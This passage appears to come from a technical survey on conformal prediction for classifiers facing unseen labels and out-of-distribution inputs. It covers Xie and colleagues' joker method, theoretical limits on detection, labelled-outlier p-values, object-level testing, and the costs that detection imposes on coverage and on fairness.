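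The user splits the total error rate into three parts, $\alpha = \alpha_{\text{class}} + \alpha_{\text{unseen}} + \alpha_{\text{seen}}$. The method first computes an ordinary conformal set at level $\alpha_{\text{class}}$ from the known labels, then chooses among three answers:

- the ordinary set alone, if $p_{\text{new}} \le \alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ and $p_{\text{seen}} > \alpha_{\text{seen}}$;
- the joker alone, if $p_{\text{new}} > \alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ and $p_{\text{seen}} \le \alpha_{\text{seen}}$;
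- the ordinary set plus the joker in all other cases.

By the coverage theorem, the prediction set contains the true label, or the joker if the label is new, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage can fail in three ways.

1. The label is new but the joker is missing. This requires $p_{\text{new}} \le \alpha_{\text{unseen}}$, so its probability is at most $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$.
2. The label is known but the method returns only the joker. This requires $p_{\text{seen}} \le \alpha_{\text{seen}}$, so its probability is at most $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$.
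3. The label is known but the ordinary set misses it. For a known label, leaving unknown ones off the list changes nothing, so the usual rank proof limits this to $\alpha_{\text{class}}$.

Adding the three gives $\alpha$.

If the user knows there are only $K$ classes, even without knowing which ones, the joker is unnecessary. At most $K$ labels can occur once, so $p_{\text{new}}$ never exceeds $(K+1)/(n+1)$. Setting $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ to this value removes the joker from every set. With ten classes and 1,000 examples, this uses 1.1 percentage points of the allowed error rate.

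### Making the sets smaller

The theorem needs a split of $\alpha$ fixed in advance, and the resulting sets tend to be larger than necessary. Xie and colleagues choose the split by cross-validation, weighing the number of known labels in a set against unnecessary jokers. They then adjust it using the estimated chance of a new label, $\hat\mu = (M_1+1)/(n+1)$. Since $p_{\text{new}}$ never exceeds $\hat\mu$, raising $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ above $\hat\mu$ has no effect, so the method moves any excess to $\alpha_{\text{class}}$. It then divides $\alpha_{\text{class}}$ by $1-\hat\mu$, the estimated chance that the label is known, because only then can the ordinary set miss a known label. With $\alpha_{\text{class}} = 0.08$ and $\hat\mu = 0.051$, the new level is 0.084.

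The paper proves that, for a fixed split and under extra assumptions, the adjusted sets reach the target coverage as the sample size goes to infinity. Only experiments support the cross-validated split. The paper acknowledges that the version with the finite-sample guarantee therefore does not perform best.

The method also improves how the data are divided between training and calibration. If the only photo of a visitor goes into the calibration set, the classifier can't learn that person's face. The method therefore puts every example whose label occurs only once into training and draws the calibration set from the rest. This breaks exchangeability, so each calibration example gets a weight proportional to the probability of the observed division if that example and the new input had swapped places. Suppose the data contain two photos of Ben, both in the calibration set. Swapping one for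 a photo of someone else would leave a single photo of Ben there, which the rule forbids. Both photos therefore get zero weight for any candidate name other than Ben. With these weights, the ordinary set again misses a known label with probability at most $\alpha_{\text{class}}$, provided the division rule is fixed in advance.

### Simulated labels and celebrity faces

The simulations used the $\theta$ model with 2,000 labelled examples, three measurements per input and a 90% coverage target. At $\theta = 1000$, a third of test labels were new. For labels that were new or had occurred once, the improved method covered 88% to 92%, depending on the size of the calibration set, and ordinary sets covered 33% to 40%. Keeping rare labels in training made the sets much smaller. With up to 400 calibration examples, they contained fewer than two known labels on average, compared with 28 to 113 when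 the examples were divided at random.

Xie and colleagues ran a test on real data, using photos of 2,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and aiming for 80% coverage. Most people in CelebA have many photos, but a small labelled sample contains only a few of each person.

| | 2,000 labelled photos | 6,000 labelled photos |
|---|---|---|
| Test photos of new people | 33% | 5% |
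| Overall coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage for new people | 92% | 55% |
| Sets containing the joker | 77% | 18% |
| Known names per set | 1.8 | 1.7 |

With 2,000 labelled photos, ordinary sets could cover at most 67% of the test photos, so the joker was essential. But these figures imply that only about 74% of the photos of known people were covered, and that about 70% of them also got a joker. The guarantee allows this because it holds only on average over new and known people.

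With 6,000 photos, the method left out the joker for 45% of new people, and about 85% of the jokers it returned were for people already in the data. The joker was therefore an unreliable flag for new people.

The joker also rarely appears alone. In the simulations, cross-validation allocated no budget to $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$, so the joker could be alone only when the ordinary set was empty. A set such as {Ana, Ben, joker} means that a new person is possible, not that one is likely. Adding the joker to every set would cover all new people without detecting any of them.

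Conversely, when new labels are rare enough, the method never includes the joker, so it covers no new labels. This happened on CelebA with 8,000 to 30,000 labelled photos, while overall coverage stayed at 80%.

Xie and colleagues also tried many versions of an alternative, which is to train a classifier with an "unknown" class and apply ordinary conformal prediction to it. "Unknown" means any person missing from the training data, including people who appear only in the calibration set. If we count the names of all those people, the two strongest versions had about 30 names per set with 2,000 photos and just under seven with 6,000. With 6,000 photos, one of these versions covered 83% of the people it had not trained on and included "unknown" in only 15% of its sets. Its novelty score, the distance to the nearest training photo, also separated new people from known ones better than the local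 outlier factor did. Using such a distance as the familiarity score would probably mean fewer unnecessary jokers.

### Classes that later get a name

The joker doesn't identify the new class. Once someone has named the class, the system can add it to its list, and several papers cover this step. In *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026), each new class arrives with labelled examples. The paper's method, PrefixCP, guarantees coverage for each class and leaves decisions about the older classes unchanged. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) predicts thresholds for classes that have no calibration data.

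*Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) studies systems that mark which pixels of an image belong to a named object and let users add names after calibration. It proves that the system misses, in expectation, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of an added object's pixels. The proof assumes that the labels are exchangeable, so an added name must be like a random draw from the same source as the calibration names. A user who adds a name because the system handles it badly breaks this condition.

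A similar problem arises when a prediction set is built from an AI agent's sampled answers, since the agent might not produce any acceptable answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reserves a flag for this case. It keeps the probability that a set contains neither an acceptable answer nor the flag at or below $\alpha$.

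### New classes from a different source

The joker's guarantee does not cover the octopus. Suppose the ten-animal classifier has 100 labelled pictures of each animal, 1,000 in all. No label occurs exactly once, so $p_{\text{new}}$ is 1/1001 for every picture, whatever it shows. With $\alpha_{\text{unseen}} = 0.02$, the method never includes the joker, and an octopus may again get the set {frog}. The data contain no evidence that new classes exist, and under exchangeability such classes must then be very rare.

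The same difficulty arises with the spectra that Sasli and colleagues took from 11 left-out classes. If each of the seven known classes has at least two labelled spectra, $p_{\text{new}}$ again takes its smallest value for every input. Ordinary sets at a 95% target were larger for the left-out classes, averaging 1.82 labels compared with 1.37 for known classes, but every label given to a left-out class was wrong.

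The guarantee can fail if new classes become more common, even when they resemble earlier ones. Suppose a conference brings so many visitors that 60% of the day's photos show new people. If they resemble the earlier one-time visitors, the system still omits the joker for 39% of them, so it misses new people in about 23% of all photos instead of 2%. Xie and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, suggesting that the data could be reweighted and that their method could be combined with one that abstains on genuine outliers.

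## How far the detection of unfamiliar inputs can be guaranteed

The system still needs a detector to recognize that a picture of an octopus is unfamiliar, and the guarantees so far limit only how often a detector flags ordinary pictures. Guaranteeing how often it flags octopus pictures requires some knowledge of those pictures, and a short proof shows why.

### A blind spot in every detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of in-distribution inputs and $Q$ some other distribution. A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible inputs into a flagged region $F$ and an accepted region $A$. Its false flag rate is $P(F)$, and its detection rate on $Q$ is $Q(F)$.

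If $P(F) < 1$, the accepted region $A$ contains at least one picture. Suppose $Q$ produces only pictures from $A$, for example by returning the same one every time. Then $Q(F) = 0$, so the detector never flags anything from $Q$.

The same problem can arise with pictures of unfamiliar things, where it looks less like a trick than it does with an ordinary cat. A new photograph of a cat is never an exact copy of an old one, so a useful detector must accept pictures it has not seen before, and some of the pictures it accepts may show other things. In the earlier example with three classes, the system accepted a fox as a dog, so its detection rate on a stream of such foxes would be zero.

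Random flagging improves the worst case only slightly. Suppose the detector flags input $x$ with probability $\phi(x)$, which averages $\alpha$ over $P$. Some input then has $\phi(x) \le \alpha$, and if $Q$ always returns that input, the detection rate is at most $\alpha$. No detector can therefore guarantee a detection rate above its own false flag rate against every $Q$, and flagging every input with probability $\alpha$ already guarantees that rate.

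### The overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

For a particular $Q$, the limit depends on how much it differs from $P$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The flagged region is one of the sets $B$, so

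$$Q(F) \le P(F) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the false flag rate is 5% and the distance between the two distributions is 0.3, no detector can flag more than 35% of the OOD inputs. More data can't raise this limit, because it holds even when both distributions are known exactly.

The table shows the bound for a single measurement that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The OOD inputs have the same spread but a higher mean. The last column gives the detection rate of the best possible detector, which flags the highest values.

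| Difference in means | Total variation distance | Bound at 5% false flags | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% |

Reducing a picture to a score cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, because every set of scores corresponds to a set of pictures. Photographs of octopuses and of the ten known animals may hardly overlap, while the classifier's top probabilities for them overlap heavily. A detector that uses only those probabilities is then limited by their overlap, which restricts it more than the overlap between the photographs would.

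### What a method can learn from in-distribution data alone

When $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap, the bound allows perfect detection, but a user with only in-distribution data doesn't know where $Q$ lies. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study whether one training method can approach the best achievable error for every pair of distributions in some collection.

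Overlap rules this out under mild conditions. Suppose there is one known class and a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD. The method never sees OOD data, so it returns the same detector whatever $\pi$ is, with error

$$(1-\pi)\,P(F) + \pi\,Q(A).$$

Accepting every input gives zero error when $\pi = 0$, and flagging every input gives an error close to zero when $\pi$ is close to 1. A single method can be near the best at both extremes only if its false flag rate and miss rate both approach zero, which is impossible if the distributions overlap. This standard is stricter than fixing the false flag rate at 5%, because it compares one detector with the best detector for each value of $\pi$.

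Detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For the standard neural networks that Fang and colleagues consider, no network size makes detection learnable for all such pairs of distributions unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in theory, but even at 32 by 32 pixels there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images.

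*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one. The paper concludes that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish whether a method can reach any desired accuracy from whether the user can know in advance how many examples this takes.

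| Assumption about $P$ and $Q$ | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| Separated by more than a known distance $\tau$ | yes | if the in-distribution region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the density of $P$ or of $Q$ changes at a limited, known rate | yes | if the in-distribution region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution region is convex | only with a single measurement | only with a single measurement |
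| The same, and $P$ has a density | yes | not with two or more measurements |

For the first row, they prove that no method can keep its expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for every non-overlapping pair. With equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, this bound is 25%, compared with an error of 50% for tossing a coin. The proof also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a perfect detector can be learned whenever it belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

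The detection guarantee in the second row comes from a rule that flags an input if no training example lies within distance $\tau$. Every OOD input is farther than $\tau$ from all training examples, so the rule detects every one. More training data only reduces the number of false flags.

However, the rule can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose an input consists of two measurements between 0 and 1, and $\tau = 0.15$. If we divide the square into 100 cells with sides of 0.1, two points in the same cell are less than 0.15 apart, so the rule can falsely flag an input only if its cell contains no training example. For $N$ cells and $n$ examples, the expected false flag rate is at most $N/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.72$, so 736 examples are enough to keep it below 5%. With ten measurements and the same $\tau$, the same calculation gives about 200 trillion examples. Real data often fill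 only a small part of the space, which reduces the number, but the user must still know $\tau$. An incorrect $\tau$ invalidates the guarantee, and the user can't detect the error from in-distribution data alone.

### A bound from examples of one OOD source

BCOPS can estimate a detection rate from unlabelled data if the OOD inputs are well separated, but labelled OOD examples allow a proper bound. Suppose a detector flags all 100 of a user's octopus photographs. If its true miss rate on octopuses were $u$, this would happen with probability $(1-u)^{100}$, which falls to 10% at

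$$u = 1 - 0.1^{1/100} \approx 0.023.$$

The user can therefore be 90% confident that the miss rate is below 2.3%. If the detector had missed five of the 100, the exact binomial bound would be 9.1%.

The photographs must be independent draws from the source, and the user must choose the threshold without them. A hundred frames from one video of an octopus don't qualify, because they aren't independent. The bound also doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs from other sources, such as photographs of bicycles.

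The guarantee does extend to sources close to the tested one. If a new source is within total variation distance 0.05 of the octopus photographs, its miss rate is at most 2.3% + 5% = 7.3%, because the two miss rates can differ by at most that distance. A user can also test several sources. If 100 examples from each of five sources are all flagged, each source's miss rate is at most about 3.8%, with 98% confidence. With 90% confidence, all five bounds hold together, and the same limit then applies to any mixture of the five sources.

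### Detection as a third risk

Learn then Test can certify this bound together with the limits on false flags and miscoverage. The third risk is the miss rate on the OOD source, $R_3(\lambda) = Q(t(X) < \lambda_1)$, with a limit $\alpha_3$. If the detector misses $b$ of $n_{\text{out}}$ OOD examples, the p-value is

$$p_3 = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n_{\text{out}}, \alpha_3) \le b\big),$$

and a pair of thresholds passes on $\max(p_1, p_2, p_3)$. The earlier proof applies unchanged.

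With 100 OOD examples and a 10% limit on the miss rate, a single test at level 0.1 allows up to five misses. If the method instead divides $\delta = 0.1$ among 1,001 rows of thresholds, the detector must flag all 100 examples. A small OOD sample can therefore be the main obstacle to guaranteeing detection, however much in-distribution data the user has.

The new limit also conflicts with the limit on false flags. Raising $\lambda_1$ reduces false flags but increases misses, so only a narrow range of thresholds may satisfy both, or none at all. By the total variation bound, both can hold only if

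$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_3.$$

For limits of 5% and 10%, the distance must be at least 0.85. In the table of normal distributions, only the largest difference in means gives a distance that large.

### P-values that use labelled outliers

OOD examples can also help a detector catch more unfamiliar inputs without weakening its limit on false flags. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, compare each input with both in-distribution examples and labeled outliers.

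1. Compute $u_0(x)$, a p-value from the rank of $x$ among the in-distribution calibration inputs. A small value means that $x$ is unlike them.
2. Compute $u_1(x)$ in the same way from the labelled outliers. A small value means that $x$ is unlike the outliers.
3. Take the ratio $r(x) = u_0(x)/u_1(x)$, which is small for inputs that resemble the outliers and not the familiar data.
4. Rank this ratio among those of the $n$ in-distribution calibration inputs:

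$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : r(x_i) \le r(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose an octopus and a cat on an orange background both have $u_0 = 0.04$. An ordinary detector treats them alike. If the labelled outliers are octopuses, $u_1$ might be 0.80 for the octopus and 0.02 for the cat. The ratios $u_0/u_1$ are 0.05 and 2, so the method flags the octopus much more readily.

The proof relies on step 1 ranking the new input and the calibration inputs in one pool, which treats them all alike. If the new input is in-distribution, its ratio is therefore exchangeable with the calibration ratios, and the usual rank argument limits the false flag rate to $\alpha$. This bound holds wherever the outliers came from.

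The detection rate has no such protection, and using labelled octopuses can make other unfamiliar inputs, such as bicycles, harder to detect. A bicycle that resembles neither group could have $u_0 = u_1 = 0.005$, giving a ratio of 1. It would then rank as less suspicious than the octopus, even though it is stranger than any calibration picture.

### Combining several scores

Users who don't know what kind of OOD input to expect can run several detectors at once. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023) found that individual detection scores work well on some kinds of OOD input and poorly on others, while a combination of scores performed more evenly.

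Their method computes one conformal p-value per score for the same input and sorts the $K$ values. In its basic form, the test flags the input if, for some $i$,

$$p_{(i)} \le c\,i, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha}{K\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right)}.$$

This resembles the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but it tests one input with many scores instead of many inputs with one score. The extra sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, which matters because they are all computed from the same image.

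The false flag rate is at most $\alpha$ by a counting argument. Each p-value between $c(i-1)$ and $ci$ gets a weight of $1/i$, and those above $cK$ get no weight. If the test flags the input at some $i$, at least $i$ p-values are at most $ci$. Each has a weight of at least $1/i$, so the total is at least 1. For an in-distribution input, each p-value is at most $u$ with probability at most $u$, which limits its expected weight to $c(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K)$. The expected total is therefore at most $\alpha$, so the probability that the total reaches 1 is also at most $\alpha$. Magesh and colleagues use slightly stricter thresholds to obtain a guarantee for the specific calibration set used.

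With five scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the thresholds are 0.0044, 0.0088, 0.0131, 0.0175 and 0.0219. An input that is unusual on only one score needs a p-value below 0.0044 to be detected, compared with 0.05 if that score were used alone. Combining the scores therefore protects against choosing a bad one, but it detects fewer unfamiliar inputs than the best score alone would when the others add no information.

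### Correcting benchmark results for chance

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC on a fixed set of test images, so the result depends on which images they happened to collect. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) correct for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, using the high-probability bounds that Bates and colleagues developed for p-values.

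AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false flag rate at every threshold. Novello and colleagues replace each measured false flag rate with an upper bound, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The corrected curve lies to the right of the original, so the area under it is smaller.

They applied this to 18 detectors from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with $\delta = 0.01$. For most detectors, the correction lowered AUROC by one to two percentage points. On images similar to CIFAR-10, the best detector, which uses distances to the nearest training images, fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. On images similar to CIFAR-100, the five best detectors had uncorrected AUROCs between 80.4% and 81.0%, a spread less than half as large as the correction. But because all the detectors used the same test images, the differences between them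 may be more reliable than the individual values.

The correction covers only false flags. The detection rates are still estimated from a finite sample of OOD images, and a similar bound for 10,000 such images would lower them by up to another 1.5 points at the same $\delta$. Even with both corrections, the result would apply only to the OOD sources in the benchmark.

Novello and colleagues also used OOD scores to build prediction sets. On CIFAR-10 at 99.5% coverage, sets based on the Mahalanobis distance had 1.85 labels on average, compared with 2.44 for sets based on label probabilities. Other OOD scores produced far larger sets, in one case with almost all ten labels.

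### Results on inputs close to the training classes

The OOD inputs that are hardest to detect come from the same field as the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) trains a classifier with artificial outliers to improve detection of such inputs. To create an outlier, GCOS starts at the centre of a class and moves in directions in which the class varies little. It stops where the nonconformity score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores, so the outliers are neither trivial to detect nor indistinguishable from real data.

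The table shows detection rates at a measured false flag rate of 5%. NCIS, a rival method, creates its outliers with an image generator. The last column shows results for GCOS with conformal p-values instead of its usual threshold, taking the best of three versions for each data set.

| OOD inputs | No artificial outliers | NCIS | GCOS | GCOS with conformal p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in unfamiliar colours | 67.5% | 75.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
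| Unfamiliar dog breeds | 20.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Defective industrial objects | 72.3% | 96.9% | 76.9% | 27.7% |
| Other eye diseases | 18.5% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 23.0% |

The result for dogs is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 100 in-distribution images. A threshold that flags five of them could wrongly flag about 9% of in-distribution images in general. The test on eye images is larger, with 7,022 in-distribution images, and there even GCOS misses almost three quarters of the OOD inputs.

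The paper suggests that the conformal version failed on dogs and industrial objects because the calibration set for each class was too small. This could explain the two dog versions with an AUROC of exactly 50%, which is what one would expect if every image had the same p-value, but not the third, which had an AUROC of 2.4%. Coarse p-values produce ties, which move AUROC towards 50%, whereas 2.4% means that the score ranked nearly all the unfamiliar breeds as more normal than the familiar ones. Two versions also had an AUROC below 40% on the eye images, where calibration data were plentiful. The score probably ranked those images in the wrong order, which a valid p-value can't correct.

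### Testing each object in a photograph

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the object one of the known classes, even when the object is unfamiliar. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) tests each box separately, with the hypothesis that it contains an object of a known class.

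The PLUM method averages the network's features inside the box and measures the distance to the nearest class centre. This distance is typically different for small boxes and for boxes cut off by the edge of the photograph, so PLUM adjusts for the box's area and computes a conformal p-value only from reference boxes of similar size and with the same contact with the edge. This is the calibration by group described in the first section, with up to eight groups.

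Lee and colleagues tested detectors trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and on driving scenes (BDD100K), with a nominal false flag rate of 5%. With one reference group for all boxes, the actual rate ranged across the groups from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL-VOC and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K. With PLUM, it ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% on PASCAL-VOC and from 2.6% to 5.8% on BDD100K.

With the same features, grouping also raised the average detection rate at 5% false flags from 20% to 63% on PASCAL-VOC and from 61% to 81% on BDD100K. A single threshold must be high enough for the boxes with the largest ordinary distances, so it misses unfamiliar objects in the other boxes.

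The choice of features mattered just as much. PLUM uses features from the last layer before the parts of the network built for the known classes, and these gave an AUROC of 93.0% on PASCAL-VOC. Features from two layers within those parts gave only 60.2% and 65.0%. This fits the earlier point about total variation, since later layers can discard differences between familiar and unfamiliar objects but can't restore them.

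The next table compares detection rates at a 5% false-flag rate. The OOD objects come from two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. SAFE trains a small extra network, VOS retrains the detector with artificial outliers, and the nearest-neighbour method needs no training.

| Method | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 40% | 39% | 57% | 61% |
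| VOS | 54% | 46% | 54% | 63% |
| SAFE | 49% | 76% | 76% | 86% |
| PLUM | 56% | 71% | 76% | 86% |

PLUM had the highest AUROC in all four tests, but at this false flag rate it did clearly worse than SAFE in one of them. It still missed 14% to 44% of the unfamiliar objects, including a zebra that resembles a horse.

The limit on false flags is approximate here because the reference boxes come from the images used to train the detector, and boxes from the same image are not independent. For nominal levels up to 10%, Lee and colleagues found that the false flag rate in any group exceeded its nominal level by at most 5.2 percentage points with PLUM and by up to 49 points with a single reference group.

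They also placed boxes on empty background to check whether PLUM responds to the object or to the photograph around it. A score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of 50% on such boxes. The AUROC was within six points of 50% in three of the four tests, but it was 73.5% in the test with PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages. Some of the 71% detection rate in that test may therefore come from differences between the photo collections, and the same problem probably inflated the ImageNet result for Learn then Test.

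## What each goal costs the other when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed

Coverage guarantees apply to in-distribution inputs, but users also receive prediction sets for the OOD inputs that the detector misses. The share of returned sets that are correct therefore depends on coverage, detection, and how common OOD inputs are.

### Right sets in a mixed stream

Suppose a fifth of all inputs are OOD, and the detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for in-distribution inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The system calibrates its prediction sets on accepted inputs, so they cover 90% of the in-distribution inputs it accepts. (Separate calibration would only limit the miss rate among these inputs to $\alpha_2/(1-\alpha_1)$.) The OOD inputs belong to none of the listed classes, so every prediction set for them is wrong.

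The table follows 1,000 inputs, 800 of them in-distribution and 200 OOD.

| False flag rate | Detection rate | In-distribution inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | Right sets | Right share of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 792 | 126 | 713 | 78% |
| 5% | 64% | 760 | 72 | 684 | 82% |
| 10% | 76% | 720 | 47 | 648 | 84% |
| 50% | 98% | 400 | 5 | 360 | 89% |

For the general formula, let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs, $f$ the false flag rate, $d$ the detection rate and $c$ the coverage among accepted in-distribution inputs. The system accepts a fraction $(1-\pi)(1-f)$ of all inputs rightly and a fraction $\pi(1-d)$ wrongly. Only the first group can get right sets, so the right share is

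$$G = \frac{c\,(1-\pi)(1-f)}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-d)} = \frac{c}{1 + \dfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\dfrac{1-d}{1-f}}.$$

The last denominator is greater than 1 unless the detector flags every OOD input. If the scores are normally distributed, any threshold that accepts some inputs also accepts a few OOD ones, so no threshold brings $G$ up to 90%. $G$ approaches 90% only when the system flags nearly every input.

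A stricter detector increases the share of returned prediction sets that are correct, but it also returns fewer correct sets. Raising the false-flag rate from 1% to 5% removes 29 correct sets and 57 wrong ones. Raising it from 5% to 10% removes another 36 correct sets but only 29 wrong ones.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong set does compared with the good a right set does. If the harm is $w$ times the good, the system should answer whenever the chance of a right set exceeds $w/(1+w)$. For an input with a given score, that chance is 0.9 times the probability that the input is in-distribution, assuming coverage is the same at every score. The best false flag rate in this example is about 5.7% with $w = 1$ and about 33% with $w = 5$. If $w$ is 9 or more, the system should never answer, because even its in-distribution sets are wrong one time in ten.

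These figures depend on $\pi$, which the user usually doesn't know. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, the detector that falsely flags 5% of familiar inputs would leave 89.7% of the sets right, but about nine in ten of its flags would be false.

### Wider sets can't cover a label that is off the list

At a false flag rate of 1%, making the sets larger can't raise the share of right sets to 90%. Even if every set contained all the labels, only 792 of the 918 sets would be right, or 86%. At a false flag rate of 5%, larger sets could reach 90%, but they would have to cover 98.5% of accepted in-distribution inputs. Every ordinary picture would then get a larger set to make up for the octopuses, whose sets would still be wrong. The user would also need to know $\pi$ and $d$ to choose the new coverage target.

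In a real example, Sasli and colleagues tested spectra from left-out classes, which got larger prediction sets than the known classes did, and every label in those sets was wrong. *MARVEL* (2026) evaluates detectors for medical images on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, accepting the most confident predictions first. Even with a perfect ranking, the error rate rises once the system accepts more than half of the images, because only OOD images remain. If it accepts them all, at least half of its answers are wrong.

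The size of a prediction set doesn't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if the picture has features that separate cats from dogs, which makes the set small but wrong. They argue that larger models, more data and training on outliers don't remove this error, because the classifier learned to tell known classes apart, not to recognise unknown ones.

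A joker can cover a new label, but in Xie and colleagues' method, adding ordinary labels to the prediction set reduces misses only for labels already in the data.

### Smaller sets for most inputs and none for some

Flagging also removes in-distribution inputs with high out-of-distribution scores, and these inputs are often hard to classify. The prediction sets for the remaining inputs are therefore smaller on average, even though the classifier is no better.

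*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that indicates the size of this effect. The researchers replaced a tenth of a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with very low-contrast versions and calibrated on 2,000 labelled images from this mixture, so all the images count as in-distribution. One of their methods produced sets of 3.5 labels on average. The figures imply that the classifier was unreliable on about a fifth of the images, whose sets had about eight labels, while the other sets averaged 2.5. A detector that flagged the unreliable fifth would therefore cut the average to 2.5 labels.

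The consequences fall on the people or things in the flagged pictures. In the example with normal scores, suppose 5% of in-distribution inputs belong to a rare group whose scores centre on 1 instead of 0. A shared threshold with an overall false flag rate of 5% flags about 23% of the rare group and 4% of everyone else. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes the same effect in diagnosis. If one patient group's scores are higher than another's by a constant, a model can rank patients equally well within each group and still have different error rates at a shared threshold.

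A separate threshold for the rare group would lower that group's false flag rate to 5%. But the detector would then catch only 26% of the OOD inputs it misclassifies as members of that group, compared with 60% under the shared threshold. Making the detector fairer between groups therefore reduces OOD detection, unless a better score separates the rare group from OOD inputs.

Rare classes often have high scores. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), a network was trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with few horses and ships. Its features for these classes overlapped heavily with those for OOD inputs, while its features for common classes such as aeroplanes stayed well apart. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to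 improve the features by linking similar images in a graph. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead sets a separate threshold for each class. Across seven networks, this kept false flag rates near 5% even when the mix of classes changed, while a single threshold gave very uneven rates.

Withholding answers can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups among the answers that remain. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that answer only when their confidence is high enough, using five data sets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the label. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a drainage tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

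Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models answered fewer inputs. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, answering only the half of inputs with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell. The models were often confident when they were wrong about this group, so a confidence threshold removed correct answers before wrong ones. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on all groups, answering fewer inputs improved accuracy for every group. This training requires data labelled by group.

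The harm does not occur in every case. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tests models that predict how pupils will answer questions and withhold about 20% of the predictions. The withheld share was 19% to 22% for every gender, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the danger arises when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. A user can check for this by counting the flags in each group.

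### Dividing the calibration data

Coverage and detection also have to share the available data. If a user sets the flag threshold with half of 1,000 examples, coverage becomes less predictable, as described earlier, and so does the false flag rate. At a target of 5%, the standard deviation of the false flag rate across users is 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.69 if all 1,000 examples are used to set the threshold.

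Checking the finished system takes still more data. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) shows that coverage alone is a poor guide to how a system with two labels will behave. A system with 90% coverage might return an empty set for the other 10% of inputs, or it might give all of them a wrong label. Zwart therefore sets the thresholds on one part of the data and uses a separate part to measure how often the system flags an input or gives a wrong single label. If the same examples were used for both, the thresholds would depend on them and the usual binomial confidence intervals would no longer apply. The check is also imprecise when the second part is small. If the system flags 15 of 300 such examples, the 95% interval for its false flag rate runs from about 3% to 8%.

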